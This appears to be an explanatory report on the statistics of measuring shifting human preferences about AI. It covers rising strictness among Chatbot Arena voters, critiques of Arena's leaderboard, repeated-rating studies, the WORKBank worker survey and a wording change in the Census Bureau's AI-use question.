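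Changes to the website seem the weakest of the three explanations. The voting page's code changed 56 times, and eleven of those changes were major. Rejections shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, around the major changes, and by the same average around 36 dates with no major change.

A sudden change in the crowd of voters can matter more than ordinary drift. On 7 August 2024, when a new OpenAI model arrived on the site, traffic jumped from about 5,800 to 7,500 battles a day. Rejections of the same frozen pairs rose by 8.7 points, as much as ordinary drift would add in about half a year. A researcher who sampled the site in July and again in mid-August would have measured mostly this sudden rise.

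All these voters chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots, so the speed of the drift may not apply to office workers or to the paid graders in the MIT study, who didn't know they were judging AI.

### What happened after August 2024

The data end just before the first reasoning models appeared. Gostev found that, in battles between the 25 best models of the time, people rejected both answers in 17 to 20 percent of cases before reasoning models, about 12 percent after o1, and about 9 percent in the latest period, in 2026.

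The drop in rejections doesn't show that voters became more lenient, because the 25 best models of 2026 are far better than those of 2024. Voters' standards may have kept rising, but more slowly than the models improved, or they may have stopped rising. To tell which, someone would have to repeat the analysis of frozen pairs on newer votes. Gostev warns that people's questions and expectations have changed since the early days.

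His figures also show that the balance differs by subject. On expert questions about software, rejections fell from 23.5 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The improvement was smaller in medicine, finance and law.

### Correcting the drift with frozen pairs

If voters become stricter towards every model at the same rate, researchers can use the change in verdicts on some frozen models to correct the verdicts on others. Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months.

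Suppose visitors reject both answers in 15 percent of one model's battles in January and in 24 percent in July. Over the same months, rejections rise by 8 percentage points on pairs that don't include this model. Subtracting those 8 points leaves 16 percent for July, so only one point of the 9-point rise is specific to the model. Without the correction, its developer would probably conclude that it had become much worse.

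Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a significant rise in rejections, averaging 1.40 points a month. Afterwards the average was 0.19 points, so the correction removed 86 percent of the drift. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend.

The method works whatever the cause of the drift. If the questions became harder for every model, votes on the frozen pairs would shift too, and the correction would remove that effect along with the effect of stricter voters. The success of the correction therefore isn't evidence that people became pickier. The correction can't remove a change that affects only some models. If many more people start asking questions in Russian, a model with poor Russian will still look worse after the correction.

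Keeping the questions fixed as well would give a stricter anchor. A site could save pairs of old answers with their questions and mix them in with the new ones. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking every voter which answer is better and, separately, whether each answer is acceptable. On the current site, a voter who rejects both answers doesn't say which was better.

They don't recommend removing all of the drift. If people need more from AI than they did two years ago, a falling acceptance rate correctly reflects their experience. Publishing both the raw and corrected figures would show how satisfied people are today and how much the models have improved by a fixed standard.

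### Whether Arena's ratings can be compared over time

Relative judgments drift less than absolute ones, but Arena's ratings still depend on which models visitors see, when they see them and what they ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited about two million battles involving 243 models. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

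"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters without announcing it, while its official list of retired models had 47 entries. A retired model keeps its old votes, but the questions voters ask change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D in 90 percent of battles on the first kind but only 20 percent on the second. On an equal mix of the two, B wins 55 percent of the time, which puts it about 35 rating points ahead. If Arena retires D while people are still asking only for the first kind, B's win rate against D stays at 90 percent and B appears to lead by about 380 points. In the full simulation, retiring D halfway through changed the ranking of all four models. Because the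 win rates are invented, the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large the error is on the real site.

Arena's ratings give less weight to pairs with many votes, and its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* claims that the scores therefore remain unbiased however often the site shows each model. This reasonably answers another of the audit's findings, that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's battles while one small company's models never exceeded 3.3 percent. But the weights can't update the votes on a retired model, which still reflect the questions people asked when they voted.

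In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it has published a list of them since June 2025. It defended showing the best models more often, arguing that this improves visitors' experience. By April 2026 its policy had changed, and Arena (2026) now describes the chance of being shown as "typically uniform" across public models.

The two sides disagreed most about private testing. Companies could try several unreleased versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

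LMArena answered that the intervals around the two scores overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company that can pick the best of many scores benefits from this noise. The paper estimated gains of 50 to 100 points from simulations, which LMArena said depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. LMArena's figure is the better estimate of the effect of luck because it is based on the site's own ratings, though the site has an interest in a low number.

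A gain that shrinks after release also creates a misleading trend, because an unchanged model's rating will tend to fall in the weeks after launch. mayerwin's *Arena AI Model ELO History* describes a tracker that charts Arena ratings to find out whether flagship models get worse after launch. A small fall on such a chart could just be a lucky score returning to normal. Changes at the top of the ranking can also be fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing a very small number of votes can change which model comes first.

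Companies can also train on the questions they receive through the site. Singh and colleagues trained one version of a model without Arena data and another on a mix that was 70 percent Arena data. On a test built from Arena questions, the first won 23.5 percent of its comparisons with a rival model and the second won 49.9 percent. The Arena data didn't improve the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge had scored the comparisons and that the test was a fixed set of 500 questions, so the result may not carry over to real votes. The experiment still makes it plausible that some of the rise in Arena ratings comes from training on similar questions.

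Arena has also changed how it calculates ratings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), ratings since 12 May 2026 have included votes from battles that the site inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. People's questions there are longer, harder and more often about coding, and only votes for one answer or the other count. Arena corrected for two biases it found in these votes, a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same company as the earlier answers. It also added such votes from March onwards, which shifted some older ratings. In July it dropped all votes on Claude Fable 5 from before 1 July on four leaderboards. Anyone comparing a model's rating copied in April with one from August would therefore need to account for a series break, as would anyone comparing Fable 5's June and August ratings on those four leaderboards.

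Retiring old models is probably the most damaging of these practices for tracking changes in people's standards, because the correction by frozen pairs works only while visitors keep judging some old models alongside the new ones. A handful of old models would be enough, as long as Arena showed them regularly and didn't change how it ran them.

### Complaints that a model got worse

Complaints that a chatbot "got dumber" are, on their own, weak evidence that the company changed it. People have made this complaint about almost every popular chatbot, and sometimes they are right, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4 between March and June 2023. But on Chatbot Arena, people rejected the answers of 17 unchanged models more and more often, without knowing which models they were judging.

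How quickly users' satisfaction falls can help to separate the two explanations. At 1.71 points a month, the drift adds fewer than one rejection per hundred battles in two weeks. Rising standards are therefore an unlikely cause of a sharp drop within days, and a changed model, a fault or a new kind of user is more plausible. Rising standards could account for much of a slow decline over a year. This is only a rough guide, because people who use one chatbot every day may adapt faster than visitors to Arena. Running the old questions again on a dated version of the model is a much better test.

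### Human ratings used in training

Companies also train models on human judgments of their answers, some relative (which of two answers is better) and some absolute (whether an answer is acceptable). If the drift on Arena also applies to the people who make these judgments, they might have rejected an answer in 2024 that they accepted in 2023. A company that pools both years' labels would then be training its model on two different standards without knowing it.

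The same problem can hide progress. In the fourteen long-lived pairs, rejections rose by 7.8 points although none of the models had changed. If a company's old model had a rejection rate of 15.5 percent in 2023 and its new model had the same rate in 2024, the company might conclude that it had made no progress, even though the new model faced stricter judges.

Relative labels are safer for combining data from different years, at least on the evidence from 2024. They can't fully replace absolute labels, because a company needs to know whether an answer is good enough to give to a customer, and the better of two answers may still be bad. Chen and colleagues argue that the harm from old absolute labels depends on what they are used for. Old labels add noise if the company wants to hold its models to a fixed standard. If it wants to satisfy today's users, it can give more weight to recent labels,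 provided it recorded when people made them.

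## Asking the same people again

Chatbot Arena's log couldn't reliably identify individual voters, whereas researchers who run a panel know who is answering. But a panelist may answer differently the second time because they are tired or never had a firm opinion, even if they haven't changed their mind. Others may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, even if they no longer agree with it.

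### How often people disagree with themselves

Test–retest reliability is how consistently people give the same answer to the same question when nothing relevant has happened in between. Researchers can report it as the share of answers that stay the same. For ratings, they often use the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when people repeat their ratings almost exactly and close to 0 when people's first ratings barely help predict their second.

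Suppose a survey asks 100 workers, in two waves, whether they would like AI to write their weekly reports. Half lean towards yes and half towards no, but each gives the answer that matches their leaning only 80 percent of the time. If a person's leaning stays the same, the chance that their two answers differ is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. In the right-hand column of the table, ten of the workers who leaned towards yes switch to leaning towards no between the waves.

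| Expected number of workers | Nobody changes their mind | Ten turn against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first wave | 50 | 50 |
| Yes in the second wave | 50 | 44 |
| Switched from yes to no | 16 | 21 |
| Switched from no to yes | 16 | 15 |
| Switched either way | 32 | 36 |

The total number of switches hardly depends on whether anyone changed their mind. The difference between the number of switches in each direction is more useful, but with 100 workers, 21 switches one way and 15 the other could easily be due to chance.

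This much noise is realistic. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI answers and then compare them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons, the same rate as in the example. When their first preference was slight, they repeated it in only 17 of 29 cases, not much better than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences.

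Some judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI answers were on a five-point scale, and no rating moved by more than one point when they saw the pair again in reverse order. But they were rating similarity, not preference, and one point can matter a lot. On the scale Shao and colleagues used to survey workers, one point separates being neutral about automating a task from being in favour of it.

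### Asking again when little has happened

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two waves, a median of 23 days apart. In each wave, the researchers rated six ideas that GPT-4o had generated for their field and one idea from a paper by other scientists. The idea from the paper was the anchor, which appeared in both waves, and the participants didn't know that they would see it again.

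The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The intraclass correlation was 0.586, and removing outliers raised it to as much as 0.74. The typical error of a single rating was 1.585 points. That means one researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.585), almost half the scale, before we could be confident that the change wasn't noise.

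The study is therefore much better evidence of noise than of the drift its title describes. Zhang and colleagues tried eight ways of handling outliers, and the average rise was statistically significant with only one of them. A separate group of 24 people, who rated the same seven ideas in both waves, raised their ratings by 0.13 points. If the true rise were 0.44, a study would need about 200 participants to have a good chance of detecting it.

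Between the waves, Zhang and colleagues tuned their system to the first ratings so that it would pick ideas the participating researchers liked better. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, but the rating of the repeated idea had risen too. The team therefore subtracted each person's change on that idea from their change on the AI ideas, which gave a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

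They conclude that the apparent gain came from a change in the raters. This is possible, and without the repeated idea nobody would have thought to check. But correcting with one noisy rating per person adds more noise. The corrected interval includes both zero and the full 0.29 points, so we can't tell from this study whether the tuning worked. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas also appeared in both waves, giving about 175 more repeated ratings that could help measure the noise.

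*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used more repeated items. Participants chose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their years on the waiting list, number of dependants and past violent crimes. Participants took up to five sessions of 60 choices, about 45 hours apart. Six choices came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them.

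Participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the choice. At 20 percent, a person's two answers to the same question differ 32 percent of the time, as in the example above, and at 6 percent they differ 11 percent of the time. Departures were rarest when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. These figures combine repeats within a session and across sessions, so they don't show that anyone's preference changed. A session took about 22 minutes, and a change of answer in that time is almost certainly noise.

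To look for change over time, Keswani and colleagues fitted a small statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much each feature counted. They then checked how often two models of the same person made the same predictions. Noise should lower agreement equally whether the sessions were two or eight days apart. Agreement fell as the gap grew, which suggests some real change, but the correlation between gap and agreement was only −0.12.

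About half of the participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Models trained on individual participants' answers had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones. For the least stable participants, the models usually got worse as more time passed after the training data ended.

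### Asking again after people have used AI

Neither study gave people much reason to change their minds between waves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where people did have a reason. The researchers built a browser extension that asked users to rate a chatbot's answer, then asked again when a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 of their 182 conversations a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating.

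| Rating of the answer | Rose | Fell | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | 0.068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | 0.083 |

On all five measures, people mostly rated the answer lower the second time. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that it had been repealed. A three-day gap in which nothing happens can't produce that kind of change.

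Still, the statistical evidence is weak. The 29 falls in clarity would be very strong evidence if they were independent, but the p value is 0.068. That is about what the test gives when four values change and all fall, so the researchers probably compared each participant's average instead of single ratings. One p value of 0.045 among five measures isn't strong evidence either. Nobody rated answers again without a related email, so the passage of time or the second request could explain part of the fall. The email also didn't prove that the person had acted on the answer.

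*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment, which makes it easier to identify the cause of a change. In two of the experiments, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person.

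Before the chats, 69.6 percent of participants in one experiment and 63.2 percent in the other had already chosen AI, so the result probably doesn't show that talking to AI won people over. The wording of the question changed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the AI chat left the overall share about the same and that talking to a stranger lowered it by around 20 points. People who had talked to a stranger also found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected.

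Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after, participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose to talk to a human. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

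This is the most convincing of the four studies on changed preferences. Everyone used ChatGPT and answered the same questions twice, but preferences shifted only with personal conversations, so repeated questioning or a general change in opinion can't easily explain the shift. However, no group went without AI, so the study can't show how preferences would have changed over a month without ChatGPT. Where participants chose their own topics, those already warming to AI may have been more likely to have personal conversations with it. The results are also older than they look, because a separate paper reported other findings from the same experiment in 2025.

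### Which changes are larger than the noise

| Study | People | Time between answers | Repeated item | Change beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 | 23 days (median) | One research idea | None clearly shown; ratings rose slightly |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | About 2 days between sessions | Six kidney choices | Small, with no common direction |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | 8 | 44 hours (average) | 71 chatbot answers | Weak evidence that ratings fell |
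| Shi and colleagues | 981 | 28 days | Choice of an AI or a human for personal talks | Towards AI, after personal conversations |

The length of the interval doesn't explain which studies found a clear direction. The kidney and browser studies both had about two days between answers, and the other two had about a month. In each pair, the direction was clearer in the study where people had used AI, or had some chance to check its answers, between the two questions. The pattern is plausible, but four studies that differ in so many other ways can't establish a rule.

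The weak results from Duke also don't mean that standards stay the same. Measuring the slow drift among Arena voters took over a million votes, and a panel of 63 people couldn't have detected a drift that slow in 23 days.

### Drop-out, repeated questions and changing products

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) list three weaknesses of controlled studies that follow people over time. Participants drop out, they behave differently because they know researchers are watching, and the studies usually last only weeks. The longest trial the paper describes ran for 12 weeks, so such studies reveal very little about how years of using AI change what people want.

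Drop-out can be severe. The kidney study began with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks. Only 404 of these completed three or more sessions, and 132 completed all five. At Duke, 41 faculty members answered the first wave and 21 remained in the final sample. If careful people are more likely to stay, the kidney study probably underestimates how often people change their answers.

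Researchers can partly correct for people dropping out by adding new people in a later wave, called a refreshment sample. Suppose 500 workers rate how much they want AI to help with their jobs, and the average is 3.2 out of 5. A year later, 300 of them answer again and average 3.6. Those 300 averaged 3.4 the first time, so half of the 0.4 rise comes from losing less enthusiastic people. The researchers also question 300 new workers, who average 3.3, which suggests that opinion in the workforce rose by only about 0.1.

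The returning workers' ratings rose by 0.2, which is 0.1 more than the rise estimated from the new sample. Either answering the first survey affected them, or people who stay in a panel change their minds more than people who leave. Comparing the returning workers only with new workers of similar age, occupation and experience with AI would make the second explanation less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

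Being questioned can affect people. One participant in the browser study said the repeated surveys had made them notice how readily chatbots agree with their users, and that they had become more critical as a result. In *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off between collecting rich data and burdening participants with check-ins. They also warn of novelty effects, in which early excitement about a tool distorts people's opinions until it wears off. A study that ends after two weeks may therefore mostly measure this excitement.

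A fixed item, such as the repeated research idea, shows whether people have become more lenient or strict in general, but not why. To measure how repeated questioning affects people's answers, researchers can ask a random half of the panel every week and the other half only at the beginning and the end. If the two halves differ at the end, the weekly questions are probably the cause. Hiding the repeated items among new ones, as both Duke studies did, makes it harder for people to remember their first answers.

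Long and colleagues point out that the AI itself can also change during a study. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by drawing every AI idea in both waves from a pool generated by a dated version of GPT-4o. Gebreegziabher and colleagues showed people the original question and answer again, so an update to the chatbot couldn't affect what they were rating.

Researchers can't use saved answers to study how a month of conversation affects people, because participants need a model that responds to them. They can keep everyone on one fixed version of the model to learn how people change while the model stays the same. They can also move a random half of the participants to the new version when it appears. The difference between the halves shows the effect of the update, and the half on the old version still shows how habits change. Neither design can continue after the company retires the old version.

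### The first answer or the later one

Researchers who are sure that a preference has changed still have to decide whether to report the old one or the new one. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one, a mixture of the two, or neither.

The main argument for trusting the later answer is that people know more by then. Someone who has cooked from an AI recipe can judge it better than someone who has only read it. Keswani and colleagues add that people often form their preferences while choosing, so the participants in the kidney study who came to focus on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them.

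The earlier answer is safer to use when later ones may be affected by fatigue. The participants in the kidney study may have tired of weighing eight features and started to ignore most of them. If so, their first session better reflects what they think when they consider all eight.

It is also safer when the product being judged has changed the preference. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, people were more willing to confide in an AI and less willing to confide in a human. If OpenAI measured its success by the later survey alone, it would take credit for satisfying a demand that its product had helped to create. Defenders of the later answer can reply that people often discover what they like by trying it, and that overruling them because they used to think otherwise would be patronising.

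Which answer to use depends on why it changed. If the difference is noise, neither answer should take priority, and it is better to ask more times. For someone whose answers match their leaning 80 percent of the time, the majority of three answers will match it about 90 percent of the time. If the person has learned something about the response they were rating, as with the repealed policy, researchers should use the later judgment. If the product may have changed what people want, researchers should publish both answers with their dates, because choosing one would mean taking a position on an ethical question that the data can't settle.

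Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that choices alone, even over many sessions, rarely reveal why a person changed. The simplest remedy is to show people both their answers and ask which they stand by and why. Researchers would need to treat these explanations with some caution, because someone whose recipe failed may come to believe they had doubted it from the start.

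## Surveys of workers, firms and forecasters

Following the same people shows who changed their mind, but governments and companies usually want to know what workers or firms in general want from AI and how many use it. That takes large surveys. Many surveys about AI have run only once, and organisations that repeat theirs have sometimes had to change the questions.

### What WORKBank measured

Shao and colleagues surveyed US workers, who favoured automation for 46.1 percent of their tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, records how much workers wanted AI to do each task and how well AI could do it at the time.

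Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues recruited 1,678 people through LinkedIn and two websites for paid work, Prolific and Upwork, and collected 7,016 ratings of computer-based tasks from the participants' own occupations. Keeping only occupations with at least ten participants left 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. Workers first described their jobs aloud in a short recorded interview. For each task, they then rated how worried they would be about losing their job to AI, how much they enjoyed the task, and how much they would want an AI to do it, assuming it could do the task completely. They answered the last question on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). A 3 meant "moderately", so it is a mild yes, and a cutoff above 3 is fairly strict.

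At least two of the 52 AI experts, who were researchers and practitioners, rated each task.

Both groups also rated the tasks on the Human Agency Scale, which measures how much a person needs to be involved. It runs from H1, where AI handles the task alone, through H3, an equal partnership, to H5, where AI can't function without continuous human involvement. On 47.5 percent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

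Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones.

| | AI can already do it well | AI can't yet do it well |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | Green Light | R&D Opportunity |
| Workers don't want it automated | Red Light | Low Priority |

Workers' desire to hand over a task correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of how well AI could do it.

### How WORKBank goes out of date

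Shao and colleagues say their results reflect early 2025, and they expect both what AI can do and what workers want from it to change. Changes in capability affect the zones differently from changes in what workers want.

Suppose the line between high and low is at 3 on both scales. Marketing managers rate compiling product lists 3.8 for desire, and experts rate AI's ability to do it 2.5, which puts it in the R&D Opportunity Zone. A year later, a better model leads the experts to raise their rating to 4. The task moves to the Green Light Zone, and the advice changes from doing research to using AI, although the managers' ratings have not changed. If the managers had rated the task 2 for desire, the experts' new rating would have moved it from Low Priority to Red Light, where AI may meet resistance from workers.

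Shao and colleagues matched start-ups funded by Y Combinator, an investment firm, to the tasks and found that 41.0 percent of the matches were in the Low Priority and Red Light zones, where workers don't want automation. This finding is more durable than it looks, because progress in AI only moves tasks from one of these zones to the other and leaves the 41.0 percent unchanged. The figure will go out of date when workers change their minds or Y Combinator funds different companies.

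The finding about human involvement will go out of date sooner. As AI improves, experts will probably think tasks need less human involvement, so the 47.5 percent figure should rise even if workers give the same answers again.

Some tasks would also change zones because of noise in the expert ratings. The experts' agreement on AI's capabilities was 0.539, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If we treat that as the reliability of one expert's rating, the average of two experts' ratings has a reliability of about 0.70. A different pair of experts judging the same systems would then put about a quarter of the tasks, or about 210 of the 844, on the other side of the line. These tasks could change zones in a second wave even if AI had made no progress. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the line runs through the middle of the ratings and that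 the experts' errors are independent.

About 105 of those tasks would move up and 105 down. Real progress would produce many more moves up than down, so a second wave could measure the overall trend quite well, but it would be much weaker evidence about any single task.

Noise in the experts' averages doesn't explain the weak correlation between desire and capability. If the workers' averages are about as reliable as the experts', removing the noise from both would raise the correlation only from 0.17 to about 0.24 (0.17 ÷ 0.70).

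The workers' ratings are noisy too, since each task got only about eight. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by 1.2 points, the average for a task has a standard error of about 0.4. A task that scored 3.2 in 2025 could easily score 2.8 with new workers. The overall 46.1 percent should be steadier, because most of these changes would cancel out.

In principle, answers to the question about desire shouldn't depend on how good AI is, since workers had to assume that the AI could do the whole task. In practice, they probably had the AI of early 2025 in mind. In the interviews, 28.0 percent of participants expressed fears or negative feelings about using AI at work, and 45.0 percent of those mentioned a lack of trust in its accuracy, capability or reliability. Better models might ease that concern but increase the fear of losing one's job, which 23.0 percent of the same group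 mentioned. So it is hard to predict whether workers' desire for automation will rise or fall.

Workers' desire for automation may not change much as AI use spreads. Those who used language models every day at work rated their desire only 0.08 points higher than those who used them less than weekly, after adjustment for their other answers, and the difference was not statistically significant. But this compares different people in 2025, so it may not reliably show how one person's views change as they start using AI.

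### The same question in a later survey

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that repeated WORKBank's questions to workers about desire and human involvement. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how the researchers chose the tasks and workers. Both papers describe 202 workers and 171 tasks, so they almost certainly use the same sample.

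| | WORKBank | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question about desire | 1 to 5, assuming AI can do the whole task | The same |
| Other questions about each task | Enjoyment and worry about job loss, among others | Whether it feels pointless, among others |
| Tasks | 844 in 104 occupations | 171 in 22 occupations |
| Choice of tasks | Computer-based, done at least monthly | Mostly computer-based, favouring frequent tasks and those exposed to AI |
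| Recruitment | Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn | Prolific |
| Ratings per task (arithmetic) | About 8 | About 4 |

The wording matches, but the tasks and samples differ too much for the later survey to count as a second wave. If the average desire for automation were higher in the later survey, the cause could be its selection of tasks that AI is likely to affect. Its other questions could also raise the average, because someone who has just considered whether a task is pointless may be more willing to have it automated.

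Both surveys took their tasks from O\*NET, so the fairest comparison would use only the tasks that appear in both. If there were fifty of these, and individual ratings varied as in the example above, the average change would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points, precise enough to detect a moderate shift in opinion. Ghia and colleagues don't give an average desire rating in their text, so this comparison would require the individual ratings.

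Ghia and colleagues found that when workers rated a task one standard deviation more pointless, their desire to automate it was 0.39 points higher. In WORKBank, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, with a correlation of −0.28. Pointless and unenjoyable aren't the same, but both results suggest that workers want to hand over the tedious parts of their jobs. This pattern will probably hold for longer than the 46.1 percent figure.

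### A benchmark built on preferences from 2025

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used WORKBank to choose tasks for *JobBench*, a test of AI agents. They selected 35 occupations with an average desire for automation above 3, favouring those with the highest total wages, and built 130 tasks from work that people in those occupations wanted to hand over. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9 percent on the harder half of the tasks.

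JobBench measures what agents can do, whereas WORKBank relied on experts' opinions. In the same harness, GPT-5 scored 8.5 percent on JobBench, GPT-5.2 scored 30.5 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 34.6 percent. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the WORKBank experts had finished rating, so many of their low ratings are probably too low by now. The JobBench scores may favor newer models slightly, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which the agents in their trial runs had together met nearly all the criteria.

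JobBench will keep testing what workers wanted to delegate in early 2025, even as new models arrive. Some tasks probably qualified because keen workers happened to rate them. If Li and colleagues surveyed new workers about the same tasks, the average desire to delegate them would probably fall slightly even if nobody had changed their mind.

WORKBank's data also appeared in the 2026 edition of the AI Index, an annual report on the state of AI, almost a year after the last worker answered the survey. Shao and colleagues list both uses on the project's website but don't mention a second wave.

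### How a new question nearly doubled AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks, is one of the longest series on AI use by firms. From September 2023 the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it broadened the question to "any of its business functions", such as marketing or accounting. In October 2026 it changed the term "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence".

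| Period | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |
| 5 to 18 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| 19 October to 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |

The first two figures come from the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. Between them, the measured share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 points in two months, then took eleven months to rise by another 7.3. A chart that joined the old series to the new one would therefore show a surge in adoption followed by a sharp slowdown, neither of which happened.

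We estimate that the new wording accounts for roughly 80 to 90 percent of the jump. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the share on the old question rose by 3.9 points in the year to September 2025. Two months of growth would add about 0.7 points at that pace, or 1.3 points at the faster pace of the new series.

Multiplying all the old figures by 1.73 (17.3 ÷ 10) to link the two series works badly for individual industries. Allen found that the share jumped by 159 percent (7.5 points) in manufacturing and by 47 percent (10.6 points) in professional services. The shares in the table follow from these figures.

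| Industry (arithmetic) | Old question | New question | Old figure × 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Professional services | 22.6% | 33.2% | 39.1% |

Manufacturers probably use AI more in the office than on the production line, so the old question missed most of their use. Asking a random half of the businesses the old question for a few more rounds would have measured the effect of the wording directly in each industry.

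In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted both series with a gap between them and marked them as not comparable.

### "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official communications. Following the order, the Census Bureau began asking businesses on 19 October whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence.

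In the first results, the share of businesses that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, and the share answering no from 65.8 to 61.9 percent.

The rise in "do not know" answers is unlikely to be due to chance. If the bureau received about 20,000 responses in each round, as it did in late 2025, chance would rarely move that share by more than a percentage point. But the fall of 0.4 points in yes answers could easily be chance. Among businesses that answered yes or no, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent. A researcher could therefore report either a small fall or a small rise in AI use from the same two rounds.

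The new name is the most obvious explanation for the extra uncertainty, but IBTimes UK points out that nobody has confirmed it. The bureau surveys different businesses in consecutive rounds, so the two groups may also have differed. A fairer comparison would be with the round twelve weeks earlier, which went to the same group of businesses under the old name.

*The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (National Law Review, 2026) says that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one for now, but that the order also calls for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. If that definition is narrower or broader, the question's meaning could change without any change in its wording, causing another break.

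Smaller surveys also have to change as AI products do. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI chatbot users in late 2025 with a list of five products. After about 80 responses, many people had written in DeepSeek and Mistral, so the researchers added both to the list in the second week. They report that this didn't change how people answered, because satisfaction with ChatGPT was similar in the early and late halves of the responses. But those halves contain 119 and 118 people, which together are the 237 who answered after the change, so comparing them can't show the effect of adding the two products.

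### Why surveys from the same month disagree

Allen compared three survey estimates of AI use in the US in late 2025, which were 18, 41 and 78 percent. The 18 percent is the share of firms using AI, from the Census Bureau. The 41 percent is the share of workers who use generative AI for work, from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of individuals. The 78 percent is the share of the labour force employed at firms that use AI, from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives.

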